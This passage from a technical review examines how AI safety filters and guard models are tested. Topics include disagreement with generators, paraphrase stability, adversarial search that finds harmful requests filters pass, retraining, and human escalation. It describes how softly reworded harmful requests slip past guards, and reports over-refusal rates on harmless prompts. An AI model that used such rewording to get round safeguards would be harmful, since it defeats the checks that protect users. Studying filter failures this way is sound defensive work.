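Those figures are weaker evidence of common weaknesses than they appear when compared with a baseline. The researchers repeated the test on the same model with no safeguard. Pairs of these runs had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests succeeded nearly every time and others hardly ever. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, and the baseline itself varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs. When the researchers controlled for how easily each request succeeded against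 the unprotected model, the average correlation between safeguards fell by 71%.

On the second model, which refused far more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34%, but so few requests succeeded that the baseline was too unstable for a useful comparison. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish a weakness the safeguards share from the difficulty of the requests, so it doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently. The main correlations also come from different adversarial versions for each safeguard, so they concern which harmful aims succeeded, not whether two safeguards failed on identical text.

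The cause of the overlap makes no difference when estimating an error rate. Knight and Leveson likewise said that failures on the same input matter to anyone relying on their programs, whatever the cause. The cause does matter for capture-recapture. If difficulty explained all of the overlap, a tester could group requests by difficulty and get a sound estimate within each group. But some correlation remains on both models after accounting for difficulty, which suggests that grouping would reduce the error without removing it.

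Errors on harmless requests can also overlap. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless prompts, and 60 of the prompts went unanswered in at least one test. If the refusals had been independent, the number would have been about 81. Some of the overlap arose because every test used the same generator, which refused 8 of the prompts even without a safeguard. But when all seven safeguards ran together, 83 prompts went unanswered, including 23 that had been answered in every single-safeguard test. Measuring safeguards separately can therefore give a poor estimate of how they behave together, even when the overlap in their errors is known.

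### When disagreement equals error

In one special case, the disagreement rate is close to the error rate. Yiding Jiang and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they trained the same neural network twice on the same data, changing only the random choices made during training, the two copies disagreed on new inputs about as often as either copy was wrong. The error rate could therefore be estimated without labelling the new inputs.

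The explanation for why error and disagreement rates match depends on calibration. Suppose a very large number of trained copies of the filter vote on each input. They are calibrated as a group if the share voting for a label matches how often that label is correct. For example, among inputs on which 80% of them vote "allowed", that label is correct 80% of the time. On these inputs, a randomly chosen copy is wrong if it votes "allowed" and the correct label is "not allowed" (0.8 × 0.2), or the reverse (0.2 × 0.8), so its error rate is 0.32. Two randomly chosen copies disagree if the first votes "allowed" and the second "not allowed", or the reverse, which also has a probability of 0.32. The same holds for any other split of the votes, so error and disagreement are equal over all inputs.

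Because both copies have the same error rate e, the error identity becomes 2e = D + 2s. The disagreement rate D therefore equals e only if s = e/2, meaning the copies share half their errors. Calibration guarantees this on average. Without calibration, copies of one model could make all the same errors and never disagree, however often they were wrong.

A filter and a generator don't meet these conditions. They aren't copies of one model, and their error rates usually differ, so the disagreement rate can't equal both. Nothing guarantees that they share half their errors, either. Even copies of one filter can be miscalibrated on the inputs that matter most. If nearly every copy has learned to treat mild wording as safe, those copies will wrongly agree that a mildly worded harmful request is safe. A company that trains several copies of its own filter would therefore still need labelled examples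 to check whether they are calibrated on its traffic.

A filter's disagreement rate with a generator can be far from the filter's error rate. On Karne's 647 indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 and Gemma disagreed on 240, or 37%, but Llama Guard 3 was wrong on 85% of all the requests and Gemma on 53%.

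## What the findings show about robustness and repair

People use "robust" to mean that a filter keeps its verdict when a request is reworded, that it is rarely wrong on the traffic it receives, or that it stops people who are trying to get harmful requests past it. A disagreement test can't show whether a filter is robust until the tester has picked one of these meanings. For example, a filter that passes everything never changes its verdict, and it is wrong only 2% of the time if 2% of requests are harmful, but it never stops a harmful request.

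### Stability, accuracy and resistance to search

A filter is stable if it satisfies the relation behind metamorphic testing of filters: a faithful rewording of an input never changes the verdict.

A filter is accurate on a stated population, such as last month's requests, if it mislabels only a small share of them.

A filter resists search if people trying to find harmful inputs that it passes rarely succeed. A claim that a filter resists search has a definite meaning only if it includes the number of attempts and a description of the searchers' tools.

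The table shows what follows for each claim from disagreements in which reviewers found the filter wrong.

| Claim | One such disagreement | Many | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Nothing, unless a faithful rewording gets the other verdict | A flip rate, but only if the tester also tried rewordings | Nothing, because a filter can be consistently wrong |
| Accuracy on a population | The error rate is above zero | A minimum error rate, if the inputs are a random sample | The filter makes few errors that the generator doesn't share |
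| Resistance to search | At least one failure exists | This kind of search works, though many failures may have one cause | This search didn't work |

It is easy to overrate a test that finds no disagreements. If a filter and a generator never disagree on 3,000 random requests from ordinary traffic, the tester can be 95% confident that their error rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, but both rates could still be 3%.

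A search that finds no failures doesn't rule them out. If 1,000 independent attempts find none, the chance of finding one on each attempt could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Failure rates among searched inputs

Suppose a search against the filter for medicines and poisons produces 200 harmful requests, and the filter passes 120 of them. The 60% failure rate applies only to the requests the search produced. To estimate the share of real traffic these failures affect, the tester also needs to know how often users send requests like these. If one request in 2,000 is of this kind, the failures affect 0.03% of traffic. If users start copying them and the share rises to one in 20, that figure rises to 3%, although the filter hasn't changed.

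Wang and colleagues reported miss rates of up to 83.9% for commercial text moderation, measured among searched inputs as the share of the altered texts they generated that a product missed. They built each product's test only from toxic sentences that the product had caught in their original form. Of 1,515 abusive sentences, Baidu's product caught 985 and Huawei's caught 598. The 917 sentences that Huawei's product missed from the start therefore don't count against it, and the two products faced partly different tests. Using only caught sentences is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the alterations, but it makes the miss rates a poor basis for ranking the products.

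A fair comparison of two filters needs the same inputs and the same false-positive rate for both, because the rate can change which filter does better. In Karne's results, gpt-oss-safeguard did better at a rate of 1%, letting through 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, compared with 177 for WildGuard. WildGuard did better at looser thresholds, letting through 80 at a rate of 5%, while gpt-oss-safeguard still let through 108 at 7.2%.

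The choice of harmless prompts used to set the false-positive rate can also change how the classifiers rank. Qwen3Guard let through fewer of the 344 requests than Latent Guard (245 against 261) when Karne set the thresholds on WildChat conversations, but more (330 against 283) when Karne set them on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The thresholds that flagged 1% of the WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. A tester who reports a false-positive rate of 1% should therefore name the collection of prompts used to measure it.

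If any of the inputs come from a search for failures, the tester has to make the same number of attempts against both filters. Suppose filters A and B each miss 10% of harmful requests, with independent errors. A tester searches against A until 100 harmful requests have got past it, then gives the same 100 to B. B catches about 90 of them and looks far better, though the two are equally good. If the tester then makes as many attempts against B and finds another 100, each filter will miss about 110 of the combined 200. If 1,000 attempts on each filter produce 100 failures in A and 20 in B, then B is harder to get past, at least by that method. A simpler solution is to use inputs chosen without looking at either filter's verdicts.

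### The same filters with another generator

Even a fair comparison of filters holds only for the generator used in the test, because the generator determines which of a filter's misses become leaks. Karne repeated the main experiment with a second generator, Qwen3-32B. The four text filters read only the request, so their scores and thresholds stayed the same and only the generator's answers changed.

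| | Gemma | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests answered, of 647 | 340 | 482 |
| Direct requests answered | 71 | 114 |
| Blunt requests answered | 12 | 27 |
| Requests answered only in softer wording | 344 | 470 |
| Of these, let through by Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 422 |
| Let through by Qwen3Guard | 245 | 293 |
| Let through by WildGuard | 177 | 229 |
| Let through by gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 195 |

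Llama Guard 3 let through 101 more requests with Qwen3-32B than with Gemma, although the filter was unchanged. The figures for Qwen3-32B may be slightly low, because Karne counted a reply as a refusal if the judge declined to label it.

WildGuard misses about 294 of the 647 indirect requests whichever generator it protects. With Gemma, about 180 of those misses were leaks. The figure for Qwen3-32B, calculated from Karne's published rates, is about 240. A more cautious generator would have produced fewer leaks, making the same filter seem better.

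A company that replaces its generator has to repeat the generator's half of the test. Reviewers' labels remain valid as long as the policy stays the same, and so do the saved scores of any filter that reads only text. The company can send the old inputs to the new generator and recount the disagreements and leaks without running that filter again. It must rebuild any filter that reads the generator's activations, because the new generator has different activations.

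Filters change as well, sometimes without the company's involvement. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested one version of OpenAI's Moderation API and warned that a later version might give different results. They suggest running their reworded inputs through each new version to see what has changed. A test report should record the versions of both systems, since its results apply only to that pair.

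### Stability under paraphrase

Researchers can measure a classifier's stability without a generator by comparing its verdicts before and after a text is reworded. Achara and Chhabra did this for OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective and Cloud Natural Language APIs, and a classifier from the company Clarifai. They either machine-translated one sentence of a comment into German and back or had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the text.

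Translation seldom changed a verdict, but paraphrasing often did. After paraphrasing, OpenAI's classifier flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had originally flagged. Perspective and Clarifai also passed most of the Reddit comments they had originally flagged.

Some of these changes were correct, because the paraphrase had removed the harm. In samples that Achara and Chhabra checked by hand, paraphrasing had made 16 of 100 harmful Reddit comments harmless, along with 19 of 200 from a collection of comments about gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation. If the Reddit figure also holds for the comments that OpenAI's classifier flagged, removed harm would explain at most 16 of every 65 lost flags, and most of the instability would be real.

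However, Achara and Chhabra's summary measure can miss instability because it is the absolute difference between the shares of inputs flagged before and after paraphrasing. Suppose a filter flags 20 of 100 comments, then passes 10 of those after paraphrasing and flags 10 others. The measure is zero, although 20 verdicts have changed. They also counted changes in each direction separately, which avoids this problem.

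Achara and Chhabra also assessed fairness by comparing how often each classifier flagged comments about different groups. OpenAI's classifier had the largest gaps, and all four had their largest gaps between sexual orientations. Unequal flag rates don't prove unequal error rates, since comments about one group may be more abusive. They are still a reason to check accuracy for each group, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one for a small group. Google's Cloud Natural Language was the fairest of the four by this measure, but it scored close to a baseline that labelled comments at random, which treats all groups alike without protecting any of them. The ranking is also rough because Achara and Chhabra used a threshold of 0.5 for every classifier instead of equalising their false-positive rates.

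In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos examined six open guard models from Meta, IBM and Google. The guards scored paraphrases of replies rather than requests. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which classified it as unsafe. Both sentences are harmless refusals, so the lower score was a mistake.

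An original reply counted as unstable if at least one of its paraphrases got the opposite label. Among replies that a guard had confidently passed, with a safety score of 0.75 or more, less than 1% were unstable. Among those it had confidently flagged, with a score of 0.25 or less, between 36% and 75% were unstable, depending on the guard.

These percentages depend on how many paraphrases the tester tries. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, 54% of replies with 15 paraphrases would count as unstable. Flip rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

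Some of the paraphrases were probably unfaithful too. A small language model both wrote them and judged whether they kept the original meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested its judgements on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the model accepted, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but the model then missed most of the true matches. One pair in the study is "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access". Only the second allows entry to people who have permission, so the guard may have been right to score it as much safer.

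### Stability without accuracy

Pinneri and Louizos tried to make the guards more stable by training each one to give all the paraphrases of a reply the same score. Using the average score as the target made labels change much less often, but the guards drifted towards calling everything safe and became slightly less accurate. A more cautious target worked better. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, this target stayed near the lower scores. Labels then changed more often than with the average, though still less than before training, and accuracy usually improved.

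After this training, the smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma had the lowest average flip rate of the six guards, at 6.5%, but it labelled only 49% of a standard set of replies correctly, about the same as random guessing. The training didn't make every guard more stable in styles left out of the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. All six guards changed their labels less often on replies they had flagged with high confidence, but three changed them more often on replies they had passed with high confidence.

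Temperature scaling also produced an apparent improvement. It makes a guard's scores more or less extreme without moving any of them across the 0.5 threshold, so it cannot change a reply's label. It can change which replies count as ambiguous, and with ShieldGemma this lowered the flip rate among ambiguous replies from 50% to 3%. A tester should therefore report the flip rate over all inputs as well as for each range of scores.

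A filter can also look stable because it nearly always gives the same answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that GPT-4o seldom changed its labels under paraphrase in a different classification task, and attributes this to a strong bias towards one label. GPT-4o was the least stable of the models when the researchers put the same content into different templates. Claude Sonnet's labels were unstable under paraphrase but stable across templates. Stability under one kind of rewording is thus weak evidence of stability under another, and a stability test should include inputs that belong under each label.

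### Retraining on found failures

If a test finds many requests that a filter wrongly passes, the obvious remedy is to train the filter on them. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) reports that retraining classifiers of spoken abuse on altered recordings greatly reduced the rate at which further altered recordings got through. Using only 20% of the data for training gave similar results. However, the test recordings contained the same kinds of alteration as the training set, so the result shows only that a classifier can learn to handle known weaknesses.

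Karne looked more closely at how retraining a filter, Qwen3Guard, changes its handling of harmless requests and unfamiliar harmful ones. Of the 647 harmful requests, Karne used 450 for training and kept 197 for testing. All wordings of a request went into the same group, so the filter never saw a reworded test request during training. Karne trained each version of the filter three times and reset its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

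The table shows average results. Recall on answered requests covers the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in indirect wording. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound alarming, and the outside benchmarks are 24 sets of harmful requests that were not used in training.

| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | Flags on harmless indirect requests | Flags on safe XSTest prompts | Recall on outside benchmarks |
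|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original filter) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels of directness, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench prompts | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
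| Both at three levels, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training on the harmful requests in their original wording helped only a little. Adding the rewrites raised recall on answered requests to 98%, but the filter then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it had learned to treat the style as a sign of harm. When Karne rewrote the harmless examples at the same three levels, that false-positive rate fell to 1.1%, and recall fell only to 89%.

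The retrained filter still flagged many harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The usual remedy is to add such prompts to the training data, so Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. This barely reduced false positives on XSTest, and recall on the outside benchmarks fell back to its original 44%. The effect was far worse when the training data included only the original wordings of the harmful requests, with recall on answered requests falling from 42% to under 4%. Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench prompts are often indirect requests on sensitive subjects, so the filter learned to classify that style as safe.

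In the last version, Karne added harmless requests with alarming words at all three levels of directness, and a penalty for scoring harmless examples differently from the original filter. These changes halved the false positives on XSTest without a clear loss of recall on answered requests. But recall fell by 13 percentage points on outside requests that use persuasion.

Karne repeated five of these conditions with Llama Guard 3 and found a similar but more extreme pattern. Training on harmful rewrites raised recall on answered requests from 5% to 99%, but the filter also flagged 38% of harmless indirect requests. Adding matched harmless rewrites lowered those figures to about 91% and 1.3%, but the filter then flagged 30% of the safe XSTest prompts. The results therefore give better support for using the same range of styles in training examples of both labels than for any particular set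 of figures.

### How far the repair extends

The improvement on Karne's own test requests is large, but the test and training requests came from the same three benchmarks, and the same language models rewrote both sets. The filter may partly have learned to recognise those models' style. Gains on the outside benchmarks, which are a better check on this, were smaller and uneven. With matched rewrites, recall on persuasive requests rose from 8% to 36%, but recall on other adversarial requests stayed at about 69%.

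Loosening the original filter's threshold is another useful comparison because it needs no training. When Karne let the original Qwen3Guard flag 2% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, its recall on the outside benchmarks rose from 44% to 53%. That is about the same as the two retrained versions with matched harmless examples, which scored 55% and 52% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The looser filter also flagged only 1.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. On the test requests that Gemma answered, though, its recall was 45%, about half that of either retrained version. Retraining was therefore the better repair for the weakness Karne found. For harmful requests in general, a company willing to accept twice as many false positives on ordinary prompts could have done about as well by moving the threshold.

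The labels in Karne's experiment came from the benchmarks, not from Gemma. A company that used its generator's refusals as labels would risk training the filter to repeat the generator's mistakes. The 160 or so indirect requests that WildGuard flagged and Gemma answered would enter the training data as harmless examples, much like the OR-Bench prompts that undid the gains, except that these requests are harmful. The company should train only on disagreements that people have reviewed, and add any leaks found by auditing the agreements.

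Once a filter has trained on a set of failures, those inputs no longer measure its error rate. They can still show whether a later version has lost the repair. Testing whether the repaired filter resists search requires searching for failures again, with at least as much effort as before.

### Disagreement as a training label

Disagreements can also supply a third label for cases that are neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter meant to mark content as "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. The developers had few examples of such content, so they used disagreements between models to find more.

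They divided more than a million training examples into two halves. On each half they trained a strict model, which tended to label content unsafe, and a loose model, which tended to label it safe. Both models then labelled the half they had not seen. If the two disagreed, the example was labelled "controversial". A larger model later helped correct errors in the labels.

The developers made one model stricter than the other by changing the mix of safe and unsafe training examples, but they describe the effect inconsistently. They first say that adding safe examples made a model more permissive, then that the strict model was the one with added safe examples. One of these statements must be reversed. The method works either way, as long as one model leans strict and the other leans permissive.

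The finished filter can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the better choice depends on the benchmark. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the largest version had an F₁ of 0.69 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode. On the first Aegis benchmark, it had 0.91 in strict mode and 0.76 in loose mode. This supports the idea that the label covers cases on which policies differ. It also means that the filter's main reported result, an average of 0.90 over seven English prompt benchmarks, is inflated, because the developers picked the better mode for each one. In either mode alone, the average is about 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 of an earlier filter, PolyGuard. Operators have to choose a mode without knowing the correct labels, so 0.86 is closer to what they should expect.

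When two versions of one model disagree about an example, it lies near that model's decision boundary, which is not quite the same as people disagreeing about it. If both versions miss a softly worded harmful request, it gets the label "safe". Karne's results suggest that the "controversial" label doesn't help with such requests. When Karne added the probability of "controversial" to the filter's score and kept the false-positive rate at 1%, Qwen3Guard let through 290 of the 344 requests, up from 245.

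### Sending disagreements to people

A live system could use disagreement between models to help decide which cases to send to human moderators. Wawer and Chudziak propose a method for this in *Knowing When to Escalate* (October 2026). They argue that the reasons behind conflicting verdicts matter as well as the amount of conflict. If models give similar reasons but reach different conclusions, the case may depend on how to weigh competing values, which is a decision for people.

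The system gives one language model five different prompts, each with a different priority: preventing harm, considering context, following community norms, protecting free expression or applying the law. Each resulting agent decides whether to keep or remove a comment and explains why. The system then checks whether at least four of the five agree and measures how similar their explanations are.

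Wawer and Chudziak tested this on 1,000 comments from a hate-speech collection that records each annotator's vote. Human disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.81 when the agents gave similar reasons but split on the verdict, and 0.73 when both their reasons and their verdicts differed. Their method had an AUROC of 0.72 for identifying the quarter of comments that divided people most, compared with 0.66 for a method that used only the agents' votes. When all five agents had the same prompt, their method no longer did better than a simpler measure of how much the explanations differed.

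This is a modest improvement, and one result doesn't fit the theory. The method treats agreement for similar reasons as the safest case to decide automatically, but human disagreement on those comments averaged 0.59, compared with 0.34 when the agents agreed for different reasons. The similar-reasons group had only 41 comments, so the difference may be due to chance. The experiment also involved no professional moderators, and its agents were copies of one model. A filter and a generator have more independent origins, but a filter that returns only a score gives no reasons to compare.

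A comment that most people agree on can need review more than one that divides them evenly. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, separates human disagreement from the expected loss from a wrong decision. Suppose the loss is 10 for leaving up a toxic comment, 2 for removing a harmless one, and 1 for human review. Yadav treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is. If half of them do, removing it has an expected loss of 2 × 0.5 = 1, so review saves nothing. If only one in six does, the expected loss is about 1.67 whether the comment is left up (10 × 1/6) or removed (2 × 5/6), so review is worthwhile even though most raters agree.

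Yadav found the same split between the two goals in an audit of an inexpensive commercial classifier on 142,658 comments. The classifier's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments that most divided raters, with an AUROC of 0.46. Asking it separately about insults, threats and other aspects, then measuring how uncertain those answers were, raised the AUROC to 0.75. But the classifier's ordinary confidence was the better guide to which comments to send for review when the aim was to reduce losses from wrong decisions.

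A company that wants to improve its policy should send moderators the cases that people are likely to dispute, while one that wants to prevent serious mistakes should first estimate how serious each kind of mistake is. The scores of dedicated guard models may be a poor guide for either purpose when content is borderline. On 435 comments, Yadav found that Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian separated toxic comments from others with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.72. Perspective reached 0.95, but it had an advantage because its training data included comments from the same collection.
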